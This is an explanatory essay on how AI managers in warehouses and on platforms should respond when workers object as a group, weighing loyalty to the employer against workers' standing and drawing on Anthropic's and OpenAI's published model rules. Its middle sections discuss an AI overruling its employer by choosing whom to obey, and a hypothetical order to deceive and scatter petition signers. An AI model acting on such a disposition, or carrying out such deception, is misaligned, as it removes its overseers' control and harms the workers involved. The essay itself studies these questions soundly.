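# Should AI managers give way when the people they direct object as a group?

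## What is an AI manager, and what is a collective objection?

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do some or all of what human managers did: assign, monitor and evaluate work. Researchers first used the term for ride-hailing and delivery apps, and now apply it to warehouses, banks and offices too. An AI manager is a software system whose outputs direct people's work by assigning tasks, setting targets or schedules, or judging performance. The people it directs may object as a group to something it has ordered, and the company that runs it needs to decide in advance whether the system will then pass the objection to a human, suspend the order, give way or carry on.

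The OECD policy brief *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* lists fifteen uses of algorithmic management software, grouped under instructing, monitoring and evaluating workers. They include allocating shifts, setting targets, tracking a worker's location and sanctioning poor performance. The software need not involve AI in any strict sense. A formula that turns barcode scans into a score counts, so the term "AI manager" is a loose one. For most purposes this does no harm, because a worker who must pick 115 items an hour has the same grievance whether a neural network or a formula produced the number. But it does affect what the system can do with a protest.

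### Platforms, warehouses and language models

*Platform work*, by Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on living and working conditions, defines a labour platform as one that involves a client who wants work done, a person who does it, and an algorithm that manages the assignment. A delivery app, for example, offers a courier a job, quotes the pay, collects the customer's rating afterwards, and can close the courier's account. *FareShare* (2025), which presents a tool for labour organisers who contest such closures, treats this "deactivation" as firing by algorithm. US law typically classes these workers as independent contractors, so a platform cannot discipline them as an employer would, and it uses its control over their accounts in place of a supervisor's warnings. Developers, teachers and others who sell their services entirely online are also closely monitored. In the survey behind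 Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026), three-quarters of respondents reported constant time tracking and half reported surveillance of their screens, according to WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026).

Warehouse software works alongside an ordinary hierarchy of human supervisors. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) describes it from the workers' side, drawing on online communities of Amazon warehouse workers and interviews with 16 of them in 12 US states. Workers log in by scanning a badge, then scan items and shelves all day. The system uses the scans to calculate each worker's rate, the number of items or tasks per hour, and workers who fall short of the expected rate risk discipline or dismissal. In the online discussions, workers said that newly hired pickers, who fetch ordered items from the shelves, were expected to pick over 200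 items an hour, and 420 in peak season. A gap of more than a few minutes between scans can count as "time off task", which the worker then has to explain to a manager. One interviewee said that more than two hours of it meant immediate dismissal.

These are self-reports from 2020 to 2022 by workers who discuss their jobs online, so the exact numbers may no longer hold, but the mechanism matters more here. The software measures and compares workers, while human managers keep some power to correct it, since they can accept a worker's explanation and clear the record. Interviewees said that being on good terms with the manager helped.

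A language-model manager runs on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, so it can talk with workers and weigh reasons. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) describes what a complete one would do. It takes a goal from a human, breaks it into tasks that depend on one another, assigns each task to a human or an AI worker, checks progress, sends the workers messages, and revises the plan when something fails. The human is "on the loop", setting the objectives and overseeing the work without approving each step. In the paper's simulations of 20 workflows, managers built on GPT-5 could not reliably reach the goal, respect the constraints and finish quickly all at once. GPT-5 is a 2025 model, so this result is weak evidence about the more capable models of late 2026.

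There is some evidence that an AI can manage people effectively. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) cites a preregistered experiment (one whose plan was fixed in advance) by Zohrehvand and colleagues, in which an AI manager raised the performance of human teams through communication alone. Such a manager can also consider factors that a rate calculator has no input for. For *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026), researchers asked people and language models to act as a manager and assign a project to either a human or an AI worker. They told each participant how accurate the AI would be compared with the human and how much the human would enjoy the task. Outside the laboratory, language-model agents have begun to run small businesses with human staff, including a shop called Andon Market.

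### How common it is

Estimates vary widely depending on who is asked and what counts. The OECD surveyed over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% said their firm had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. The OECD attributes the high rates to its broad definition, which includes programs that only log working time. Tools that evaluate workers, a category that includes target-setting, were much rarer outside the United States, at 35% in the four European countries and 11% in Japan.

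Employees report less algorithmic management than managers do. In Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), which uses a 2024 survey, 19% of EU employees say that a computer program monitors their performance, 18% that one allocates their tasks, and 10% that one determines their working hours. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025), which uses a survey of 70,316 people, reports a higher figure for hours, with 24% of EU workers having their working time allocated automatically. The difference is probably partly due to wording, since a program can allocate shifts that a human has in effect determined. About 2% of workers in the 2025 study were subject to every form of digital monitoring and algorithmic management it covered.

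The most recent figure comes from the Flash Eurobarometer, a European Commission poll of companies published on 14 October 2026. EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) reports that 42% of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies in the EU use "AI and algorithmic management" and that another 21% plan to. This figure doesn't measure how many firms have an AI manager, because the question combined the two technologies and the most common use was customer service, at 47%. The 47% must be a share of users, since only 42% of all firms use the technology, and The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) also presents it that way. On that reading, the 36% who use these tools to monitor performance and productivity are about 15% of all firms, and the 30% who use them for logistics, planning and staff scheduling are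 about 13%.

In the same poll, 90% of companies said that people take the decisions, and companies described only 2% of decisions as fully automated. So the typical AI manager of 2026 has a human involved in its decisions, though it is less clear how much that human can do. Among the managers in the OECD survey who use these tools, 28% said it was unclear who was accountable when a decision turned out wrong, and 27% said they could not follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations. A supervisor who cannot follow how the software set a target can still approve it, but would find it hard to defend it to a group of workers who say it is too high.

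Employees under algorithmic management have things to object to. Eurofound found that they report more strain and higher demands, above all in the amount and pace of work. Performance monitoring was most consistently associated with poor health and well-being. The data come from a single point in time, and part of the pattern may come from employers introducing the software where the work was already hard.

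### Objections, complaints and workarounds

A collective objection is a protest by several affected workers who act together against an order, a target or a rule. They may sign a petition, refuse the work, log off an app at the same time, strike, or speak through a representative such as a union. The objection doesn't need to involve a minimum share of the workforce. A letter signed by five pickers counts, although a manager might reasonably read it differently from one signed by forty.

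One worker's complaint usually concerns a fact about that worker. An Amazon worker told Cheon and Erickson that the system had once recorded an hour of her work as a break; she explained, and her manager believed her. Another said that such explanations sometimes fail and end in a verbal warning. Somebody can check the fact, and if the worker is right, correcting one entry settles the dispute. A collective objection more often accepts that the software has applied the rule correctly and objects to the rule itself. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) make the related point that a system can comply with every requirement of data-protection law and still impose unreasonable targets. Correcting records one at a time would never challenge such a target.

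A single person can also complain about a rule. One person Cheon and Erickson interviewed thought it unfair that the rate took so little account of large and awkward items. If forty workers each filed that complaint separately, they would share a grievance but would not have acted together, and software that handles complaints one by one might log forty unrelated tickets.

Quiet workarounds are harder to tell apart from protest because workers also use them to resist a target, but they do so without telling management or making a demand. Cheon and Erickson's interviewees called them "tricks". One picker printed the barcodes for items and shelves and scanned them in one spot instead of walking the aisles. A stower (someone who loads items onto shelves) with ten copies of a book scanned the same copy ten times and then shelved the pile. Some pickers who were given a badly spread-out route logged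 out for five minutes so that the system would give it to somebody else.

Tricks can even make a target look easier than it is. The picker with the printed barcodes appears very fast in the data, so an AI manager that set next month's rate from this month's scans could take that as a sign that the target was easy, and raise it. Some tricks involve cooperation. One worker described asking a friend at a nearby station to scan an item for him while he was away, so that the system would not mark him as off task. The two acted together, but this was not a collective objection, because they hid what they did and asked for nothing. Cheon and Erickson compare these tricks to the "work games" that the sociologist Michael Burawoy observed in a factory, where workers got satisfaction from beating the quota and the company got its output. A lack of open protest on the floor is therefore weak evidence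 that a target is acceptable.

### The four responses

To escalate is to pass the objection to a human who can change the decision, not to a help desk that can only record it. To pause is to suspend the disputed order and return to the last undisputed arrangement until someone settles the matter. To defer is to let the workers' view decide the matter. To continue is to keep the disputed order in force.

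Pausing, continuing, escalating and deferring concern different things, so they don't form a single scale from soft to hard. Pausing and continuing determine what happens to the order in the hours or weeks before the objection is settled, and a rule that chooses between them is an interim rule. Escalating determines who decides, so a system can escalate an objection whether it pauses or continues the order. Deferring ends the dispute, so no interim rule is needed, although a sensible system would still tell a human what it had done.

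In a hypothetical warehouse, an AI manager sets the work rate for 60 pickers. On Monday it raises the rate from 100 to 115 items an hour. By Wednesday, 41 of the pickers have signed a statement saying they cannot meet the new rate safely and asking for the old one back. A human site manager can restore it.

Raising the rate from 100 items an hour to 115 cuts a picker's time for each item from 36 seconds to a little over 31. If all 60 pickers kept up, the warehouse would gain 900 items an hour, so the company has a reason to want the higher rate. Nineteen pickers did not sign, for unknown reasons. They may find the new rate manageable, they may fear trouble, or nobody may have shown them the statement.

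| What the AI manager does on Wednesday | Rate on Thursday morning | Who settles the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Continues, and does nothing else | 115 | Nobody; the order simply stands |
| Continues and escalates | 115 | The site manager |
| Pauses and escalates | 100 | The site manager |
| Pauses, and does nothing else | 100 | Nobody yet |
| Defers | 100 | The pickers, whose request is final |

A picker who manages 105 items an hour on Thursday has met the required rate if the system has paused or deferred. If it has continued, the same picker is ten items short every hour and may be disciplined, even if the site manager is already reading the statement. Pausing and deferring have the same effect on Thursday but may differ on Friday. The site manager can end a pause by looking into the safety claim, rejecting it and bringing back the rate of 115, whereas a deferral stands unless the company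 issues a new order. If the system pauses without escalating, the old rate returns but no one with authority knows there is anything to decide, and if this goes on long enough, the pause becomes a deferral without anyone having chosen it.

All of this assumes that the system can receive the statement. A language-model manager can read it, but a program that only turns scans into rates cannot. Such a program will continue by default unless its developers have built in contestability, which is a way for affected people to challenge a decision and get it changed when the challenge is sound. Without it, the screens would still show 115 on Thursday, despite the 41 signatures, until a human stepped in.

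## Whom does an AI manager answer to, and what does it owe the workers?

A language-model manager that reads the pickers' statement on Wednesday has to decide how much weight to give it, and that depends on whom the manager answers to. A party whose instructions an AI system should follow is usually called a "principal". In the warehouse example, the company is a principal because it deployed the manager and chose its goals. The pickers usually aren't principals. The manager's orders affect how fast they work and whether they face discipline, but they can't give it orders.

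Many human managers are in the same position. A shift supervisor takes instructions from the company, not from the shift. A landlord's letting agent deals with the tenants every week and owes them honesty and lawful treatment, but doesn't have to lower the rent because they ask. So if the workers are not principals, they can't give the manager orders, but the manager might still owe them truthful answers, a hearing, some care for their safety, or a refusal to carry out certain orders against them.

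Law, custom and conscience mostly determine whom a human supervisor answers to and what the supervisor owes the workers, but a language model's developer has to decide much of this for the model in advance.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written down

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a long document on how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and conduct that Anthropic intends and trains for in its model, Claude. OpenAI's document is the Model Spec, which the company revised on 29 October 2026.

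*Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's summary, lists three kinds of principal: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users of those products. In a warehouse, the operator would be the warehouse company or the vendor that sold it the software. Askell and colleagues want Claude to treat instructions from anyone else as information rather than orders, while still dealing with those people decently.

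OpenAI ranks instructions by where they come from. In the previous version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) put its own fixed rules at the top ("root" level), followed by its adjustable system rules, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and finally guidelines that context alone can override. Quoted text and the output of other programs have no authority. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found this chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

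Neither list has a separate category for people the model manages, so they have to fit into an existing one. Which one depends partly on how they communicate with the model. A picker who only scans barcodes supplies data and gives no instructions. A picker who types a question into a staff app is probably a user, because OpenAI counts anyone who uses a third-party application built on its models as one. That picker's requests carry some authority, so the manager should explain the new rate when asked, unless the company has a rule against it. But the developer's instructions outrank the user's, so the picker can't get the old rate back by asking for it. Forty-one pickers can't either, because a message's authority depends on its source and not on how many people send it.

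A signed statement that somebody scans and uploads would count as quoted material, with no authority. It can still give the manager reason to act, as a thermometer reading does when the building is too hot. OpenAI also allows a higher-level instruction to delegate authority to such material, so the company could tell the manager to restore the previous rate whenever more than half of a shift signs an objection. The manager would then defer to the pickers on the company's orders, and the chain of command would be intact.

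Some duties in both documents extend to people without authority. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values behind the new Spec as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected, and the pickers are plainly among them. Honesty means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of. Anthropic argues, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, that people need to be able to trust what AIs tell them, and more so as AIs become more capable and influential. That reason applies to a picker as much as to a director. Under either document, a manager might decline to explain why the rate went up, but it should not invent a safety study to justify the increase.

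When the model disagrees with an order, both companies want it to object openly and leave the decision with humans. As Mowshowitz describes the new Spec, the model should warn people who are making a mistake without substituting its own judgment for theirs, flag its disagreements, and accept correction. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, notes that when Claude disagrees with Anthropic, it may at most conscientiously object, which means openly declining to take part.

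The model should also refuse some orders no matter who gives them. Under a passage of the constitution quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, like a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters or an employee who refuses to break antitrust law. OpenAI's root-level rules forbid breaking the law, and Mowshowitz reports that the new version emphasizes this more and physical harm less.

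Mowshowitz found two other changes that matter more for a manager than for a chatbot. OpenAI moved the principle about controlling and communicating side effects from the root level to the user level, where an explicit instruction can override it. If extra injuries count as a side effect of a higher rate, an employer could perhaps tell the manager to disregard them, unless a firmer rule applied. OpenAI also added a note that the model should not get around a prohibition by delegating. A manager does nearly everything by delegating, so this should mean it can't order a picker to do what it may not do itself.

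All of this describes what the companies are aiming for, which may differ from how their models behave when they manage people. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, according to Newsroom America. The online edition of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* includes a similar warning, and it covers only the company's general-access models, so a model built for a specialised use might follow different rules. According to a critique in Lawfare, the constitution leaves Anthropic with ultimate authority while the implications for developers and end users are "thinly specified". Workers may not even be users, so they have less to go on. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the focus on values as a way to prepare models for situations their instructions don't address, and a dispute between an employer and its staff may often be one of these.

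### The case for loyalty to the employer

Accountability is one reason for an AI manager to follow the employer when most of the staff object. A company has directors, assets and a legal identity, so workers can sue it, inspectors can fine it, and its owners can replace the people who run it. Nobody can do these things to a model. If the manager put the rate back to 100 on its own judgment and the evening lorry left half empty, the company would bear the loss from a decision that no one in it had made. If the manager follows an order and somebody gets hurt, it is at least clear who gave the order.

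But that is clear only if a human gave the order. In the example, the AI manager itself raised the rate from 100 to 115. The company may have told it only to increase output without endangering anyone. In that case, 115 is the manager's own guess at how to carry out the instruction, and loyalty to the company doesn't require the manager to defend it. A statement from 41 pickers that they can't meet the rate safely is evidence that the guess was wrong. This situation may be common, given how many managers in the OECD's survey were unsure who was accountable for the software's mistakes.

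Another premise is that employers and workers both need to be able to predict what the system will do. OpenAI gives this as a reason to write default answers into the Spec instead of having the model derive them from general principles each time. A manager that judged each petition from scratch might give way to the night shift and refuse the day shift on the same facts. This is an argument for clear rules, but a clear rule doesn't have to favour the employer. A rule that pauses any new rate if a third of the shift objects is as predictable as one that keeps every rate until the site manager changes it.

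The remaining premise concerns an AI that chooses whom to obey. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and that its models should follow the chain of command rather than pursue that goal autonomously. If an AI manager could decide that the pickers have a better claim to its obedience than the company does, its own judgment would determine who is in charge. Even if it were right about the pickers, the same disposition could lead it to obey a group with a forged list of signatures, a group with a good story and bad intentions, or nobody. Outsiders would find it hard to tell these cases apart until afterwards. This premise seems the most important of the three, and it matters more as AI managers become more capable and run more workplaces.

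Even so, this argument counts only against a manager that overrules its employer, not one that escalates the objection or pauses the order under a rule the company approved beforehand. Loyalty doesn't require silence, since a company would usually want to know that two-thirds of a shift consider a target unsafe. A human manager who hid this would be serving the company badly. The chain of command also leaves room for raising the objection, because OpenAI treats an instruction as inapplicable if the model suspects that it is mistaken, or if it conflicts with the implied intent of a higher-level instruction. So a manager could question the target of 115 for the company's sake, without taking the pickers' side.

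### The case for the workers' standing

A person has standing in a dispute when they have a recognised claim to be heard, to be given reasons, and to have their objection properly considered. Standing is weaker than authority, since a person with standing can still lose.

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024), in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, studied how workers claim a role in governing AI. From an archive of over 300 collective actions in the technology industry between 2010 and 2020, they examined the 25 that directly involved AI. These included protests by people whose work AI systems control and by the engineers who build such systems. The workers argued on three grounds: that they were subject to the harm, that they should have a say over the product of their labour, and that they knew the system first-hand. The archive relies mostly on English-language news, so it is better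 evidence of how workers argue than of how often they do so.

Subjection is the most obvious ground in a dispute over targets. Delivery riders in China showed that their apps sent them on dangerous routes to save time, such as against the traffic on a one-way street. The riders took the risk so that the platform could deliver faster. The pickers could likewise argue that they are getting sore backs so that the company can gain the extra 900 items an hour. It seems reasonable that people who bear the burden of a decision should have a chance to contest it.

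This can't amount to a right to decide, however, because too many people are subject to too many decisions. Students are subject to their grades, and the warehouse rate affects customers and shareholders too. The claim is plausibly stronger when the harm is more serious and when leaving is harder. Adams-Prassl, Ferreras and colleagues emphasize the difficulty of leaving in *Current AI Challenges to the Future(s) of Work*. They call workers "labor investors", who put their time, physical well-being and future into a firm. A shareholder can spread money over many companies, but a worker usually can't do the same with a working life. Workers still have almost no say in running the firm, although shareholders get one in return for their investment.

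A similar point weakens one of OpenAI's reasons for giving developers so much latitude. OpenAI expects that a developer whose rules are too strict will lose customers to its competitors. This is plausible for a shopping assistant, since an annoyed customer can close the tab, but a picker who dislikes the manager has to find another job. The pickers also accepted this job when the rate was 100, which counts against the defense that they agreed to the work and its pay and remain free to leave.

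Adams-Prassl and colleagues argue that people in a democracy expect to shape and consent to the decisions they must comply with, but most have no such influence over the rules that govern their working day. Corporate law gives investors the power to run the firm, employment law gives the firm broad power over workers, and neither gives workers a say over the investors. Algorithmic management makes this worse because it has offered workers few ways to object. They conclude that workers have a right to share in governing their working conditions, through institutions such as collective bargaining and works councils (elected bodies that represent staff).

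One can accept all of this and still doubt that an AI manager should therefore obey the pickers, because the argument is about how law and firms should distribute power. Software that redistributed power on its own initiative would raise the worry about AI choosing whom it answers to, even if it chose well. The argument does support the more modest conclusion that a company shouldn't use an AI manager to close off the few channels workers have.

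Control over the product of one's labour is a weaker ground for objecting in a dispute about speed. Most of Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's examples concern what happens to the product. Microsoft employees objected in 2018 to a bid for a US military cloud contract, and people who label images for AI training objected to tagging photos of naked people in their homes. A picker rarely cares where a parcel is going. The claim fits better if it means that the target uses up the pickers' own effort and health, but that repeats the subjection argument. Control over the product would matter more if the pickers refused to pack a shipment because of what it was for.

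Workers' knowledge of the work matters a great deal. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan trace claims based on such knowledge back to 1986, when a group of computer professionals, including 14 employees of AT&T, wrote to President Reagan that the software for his missile-defence programme was too error-prone to run responsibly. The pickers know more mundane things, such as that a certain aisle is blocked every afternoon or that this month's orders are full of heavy boxes, while the scan data may show only that people have slowed down. Even a company that cares only about output therefore has a reason to listen to them, and so does a manager loyal to it. But while the pickers can tell whether a rate of 115 is bearable, they probably can't tell whether the site will lose its largest customer at 100. They also have an interest in a lower rate, so their statement needs some interpretation.

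### A harsh order and an unlawful one

Suppose the site manager personally chose the rate of 115, which breaks no law but will exhaust most of the pickers. Under the loyalty argument, the AI manager should issue the order and tell the site manager that the rate looks too high. Under the standing argument, the pickers are entitled to a true account of where the number came from, a way to reach the person who can change it, and a considered reply. An AI manager could meet both sets of demands.

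The two arguments lead to different conclusions if the site manager considers the statement and still says no. Loyalty then implies that 115 stands. Adams-Prassl and colleagues would presumably answer that the pickers should have had a share in the decision from the start. They may well be right, but a law or an agreement would have to give the pickers that share, and an AI manager can't create either. If the company has already signed an agreement with a union about how it sets rates, following that agreement is part of being loyal to the company.

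If the company tells the manager to assign work during a rest break that the law guarantees, none of the reasons for loyalty supports obeying. The company has no authority to waive the law, so its accountability can't justify the order. A manager that keeps to the law is at least as predictable as one that breaks it on request. A manager that refuses also hasn't switched to taking orders from the pickers. OpenAI's ranking places the ban on breaking the law at the root level, above any developer instruction. The manager ought to refuse however many pickers object, even if none do.

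Refusing is more awkward for an AI manager than for a chatbot, which can simply decline to answer. If the manager stops working altogether, 60 people have no schedule. If it does nothing, a schedule it issued earlier may stay in force without the break. OpenAI's fallback is inaction when two root-level principles conflict, but it is not obvious what inaction means for a system whose last order still applies. The sensible course is probably to schedule no work during the break, keep the rest of the schedule, and tell the company what it has done and why.

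Real disputes are often harder to classify. The pickers in the example say that they can't meet the new rate *safely*. If they are right, 115 might breach the employer's legal duty to protect them, which would make the order unlawful and not just harsh. Nobody on the warehouse floor can settle that by Thursday morning. The AI manager can't treat every allegation of illegality as true, because any group could then block any order by calling it illegal. But if it waited for a court to rule, it might spend months carrying out an unlawful order. It has to get the claim to a human who can take legal advice, and the worse the possible injury, the faster it has to do so. The published rules may not help much with such cases. Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the revised Spec is that in many of its added examples several reasons point to the same answer, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult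 cases.

### Mass refusal as a check on power

Another argument for giving way holds even if the pickers are wrong about the rate. Large undertakings depend on many people, such as soldiers, clerks and warehouse pickers, who can refuse orders. If enough of them refuse, the order fails or becomes too hard to enforce. People in charge know this, so they avoid giving some orders, even where courts and elections are weak. An AI that did the work of all these people and never refused would remove this check on those in charge.

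Askell and colleagues make a version of this argument in Anthropic's constitution. They say that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed "many hands", and they want Claude to see itself as one of those hands and refuse to help. They compare this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters, or an employee refusing to break antitrust law.

The argument applies less directly to an AI manager, because the AI replaces the supervisors who used to pass on orders, not the pickers. Supervisors can also refuse or soften an order, as the Amazon managers did when they accepted a worker's explanation and cleared the record, and that protection is weakened when software replaces them. But as long as the company needs the pickers, they can still resist an ordinary target by refusing to work at 115, however obedient the AI manager is.

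A more basic reply is that Anthropic's argument concerns only illegitimate power. A company is not seizing power when it openly announces a lawful rate under employment contracts and courts and inspectors can overrule it, even if the rate is miserable. If the argument covered every lawful order that most workers disliked, the AI would have to decide whether each disputed order was legitimate, which is the sort of discretion it should not have according to the loyalty argument. Mass refusal can also serve bad ends. A workforce might refuse to train new colleagues because of their race, and an AI manager that treated the number of objectors as a sign of legitimacy would support the refusal.

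This reply succeeds against the idea that the AI manager should refuse to enforce 115. It is less convincing about what the manager may do to the protest itself. Workers can refuse together only if they can find out that others object too, and an AI manager has a good deal of influence over that. It decides who works next to whom and when each person takes a break. It can talk to each picker separately and, within minutes, move tasks away from the people who signed. Adams-Prassl and colleagues mention employers who already use sophisticated tools against unions.

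Suppose the company ordered the manager to scatter the 41 signers across different shifts and tell each of them that the others had withdrawn. The false message would break the honesty rules in both documents, and scattering the signers would be illegal in some countries. Even where scattering them is legal, it would damage the check that the many-hands argument is about. So the argument gives an AI manager a reason not to help break up a protest, though not a reason to grant what the protesters want.

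It is uncertain whether Anthropic's rule against illegitimate power would cover an order to isolate objectors. Isolating workers over one petition at one warehouse is far less serious than soldiers firing on a crowd. But Adams-Prassl and colleagues point out that most companies buy their software from a small number of suppliers, and that automated systems can direct workers in cities around the world or carry out mass layoffs without human input. If the same order were built into a product that runs thousands of workplaces, it would be much closer to the kind of power that the constitution tells Claude not to assist.

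## What does it show when many workers object at once?

The 41 pickers who want the old rate back may have noticed a danger that doesn't appear in the scan data. They may believe that the company has no right to impose the new rate, regardless of the data. Or they may want better terms and be bargaining for them together. A collective objection often combines all three reasons. Each calls for a different answer, and an AI manager can't tell which one to give just by counting signatures.

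The 41 workers' statement is evidence about whether people can pick 115 items an hour without getting hurt. The AI manager should investigate, and correct the rate if the workers are right. If a careful investigation finds that 115 is safe, the statement no longer counts for much as evidence, even if all 41 still hate the rate.

An investigation would not settle a claim about the pickers' rights. They may argue that no employer has the right to make them risk injury for the sake of output, or that the company should have consulted them before it changed their working conditions. Either claim is as strong with one signature as with 41. Someone with authority has to decide whether the right exists and whether the order violates it, and then give reasons.

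In bargaining, the number of signatures also matters because it indicates how much output the company would lose if the signers slowed down or walked out. The pickers might accept 115 for higher pay, or settle for 107. Only someone who can make an offer can resolve this, so fact-finding would not help.

A manager that misreads why workers object will respond badly. If the rate injures people, a bonus for meeting it makes things worse. If the pickers are angry that nobody consulted them, a chart showing that most of them can reach 115 will probably make them angrier. Coordination also weakens an objection as evidence but strengthens the workers' bargaining position. If one colleague talked 40 others into signing, their signatures are poor evidence about safety, but a group that well organised can also strike.

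The pickers say that they cannot meet the new rate safely and want the old one back, and that statement fits all three readings. A language-model manager could ask them what would resolve the matter. Pickers who would accept the result of a safety inspection are mainly disputing a fact, while those who would accept more money are mainly bargaining. Some would accept neither. But people may not answer frankly, especially when the system that sets their rate is asking.

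### Why people keep quiet about shared problems

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, distinguished two responses to an organisation that is letting people down. They can leave, which is exit, or they can complain and try to change it, which is voice. Hirschman treated exit as generally requiring no sacrifice unless loyalty held people back, whereas voice takes time, effort and sometimes money.

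Freeman and Medoff argue in *What Do Unions Do?* that workers who don't quit tend not to speak up alone, partly because many working conditions are public goods, meaning that they affect everybody on the site at once. Their examples include safety, heating and the speed of a production line, and a work rate that applies to a whole shift is also a public good. A picker who spends two evenings preparing a case against the rate of 115 does all the work, while all 60 workers share the benefit. Each worker therefore has a reason to "let Harry do it", as Freeman and Medoff put it, and if everyone reasons this way, nobody prepares the case.

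Their other reason is fear, because an employer can dismiss a worker who complains, and the worker usually can't immediately find another job at the same wage. Freeman and Medoff note that US law protects workers from retaliation when they act together, even without a union, but gives much less protection to a non-union worker who protests alone. Acting as a group spreads the effort and makes reprisals harder.

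So the AI manager would have learned little from a quiet Monday and Tuesday, even if nobody was using tricks to keep up. Resignations aren't a good guide either. Freeman and Medoff argue that a company that relies on them responds mainly to the workers most likely to leave, who are generally young and can easily find other jobs. It can largely ignore an older picker who would lose seniority by moving and whose back may be the first to suffer. A petition can include people who would never quit.

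How suddenly an objection arrives also depends on whether workers have other ways to complain. Freeman and Medoff (1979) reported in *The Two Faces of Unionism* that 99% of major US union contracts allowed workers to file grievances and 95% provided for arbitration, while relatively few non-union firms had comparable procedures. In a warehouse without such a procedure, a sudden petition may reflect months of discontent.

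Voice is also only useful if somebody has to act on it. Lewin, in *Unionism and Employment Conflict Resolution*, criticises Freeman and Medoff for emphasising voice and neglecting power, which Lewin considers necessary to any account of workplace conflict. The criticism seems fair in the case of the warehouse, because a company that learns from the statement that a rate of 115 is hard on its staff may still keep that rate if it is profitable. The pickers' ability to stop work might be what changes its mind.

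### How much 41 signatures prove

The manager can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much the signatures should change its estimate of the danger. Suppose that before Wednesday, it thinks there is a 20% chance that the rate of 115 is unsafe and an 80% chance that it is only unwelcome. Suppose each picker has a 70% chance of signing if the rate is unsafe and a 50% chance if it is only unwelcome, since people also sign petitions against safe things they dislike. These numbers are invented to show which assumptions matter.

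An unsafe rate would produce 42 signatures on average, and a merely unwelcome one would produce 30, so 41 fits an unsafe rate much better. The likelihood ratio measures how much better. Each signature is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 times as likely if the rate is unsafe, and each missing signature is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 times as likely. If the pickers decide independently, these factors multiply:

1.4⁴¹ × 0.6¹⁹ ≈ 60

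A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by 60, which gives 15 to 1, or about a 94% chance that the rate is unsafe.

That looks like a strong reason to restore the old rate, but it depends heavily on the pickers deciding independently. Under the same assumptions, a petition with only 30 signatures would reduce the chance of danger from 20% to about 0.1%, yet half a shift calling a rate unsafe should not make anyone that confident it is safe.

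In reality, pickers talk at breaks, copy people they respect and sign because their friends have. Statisticians measure this with an intra-group correlation, which here is how similar the decisions of two pickers on the same shift are, beyond what the safety of the rate explains. It is 0 if they decide independently and 1 if they always decide the same way. Survey researchers use it to estimate how many independent people would give as much information as the group. For *n* people with correlation *r*, the number is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). With a correlation of 0.2, the 60 pickers count as 60/12.8, or about 4.7 independent ones.

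If 41/60 of those 4.7 sign, the likelihood ratio falls from 60 to about 1.4, and the chance that the rate is unsafe is only about 26%.

| Correlation between pickers | Independent pickers they count as | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the rate is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 94% |
| 0.05 | 15.2 | 2.8 | 41% |
| 0.2 | 4.7 | 1.4 | 26% |

This correction is approximate because it shrinks a likelihood ratio using a formula meant for estimating averages in surveys. A fuller, beta-binomial model, in which each shift has its own general readiness to sign, gives about 23% for the same correlation of 0.2. The difference between the two results is small compared with the drop from 94%.

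More signatures from the same group add little evidence, because with a correlation of 0.2 even an enormous group provides no more evidence than five independent people. A similar petition from a night shift that had not heard about the first one would be stronger evidence than another 60 names from people who had. But the manager doesn't know the correlation, and the obvious way to estimate it is to track who talks to whom before signing. That would mean surveilling workers who are organising, which seems hard to justify for the sake of a better estimate.

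Asking for reasons that somebody can check is usually more useful. If a picker writes that nobody has had time to fetch the trolley since Monday, so people are lifting the heaviest boxes by hand, the site manager can go and look. Suppose this check has an 80% chance of confirming the report if the rate is unsafe, but only a 10% chance if the rate is merely unwelcome. Confirmation then multiplies the odds that the rate is unsafe by eight, which raises the probability from 26% to about 73%. Without the petition, confirmation would have raised it from the original 20% to about 67%. If the site manager instead finds everyone using the trolleys as usual, the probability falls from 26% to about 7%.

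So one picker with a checkable reason can count for more than 41 signatures. The head count is still useful because it suggests the matter is worth checking, and because 41 people are likely to supply more reasons than one person would. A 26% chance of injuring people may also justify action, depending on how bad the injuries would be.

### What spoils the signal

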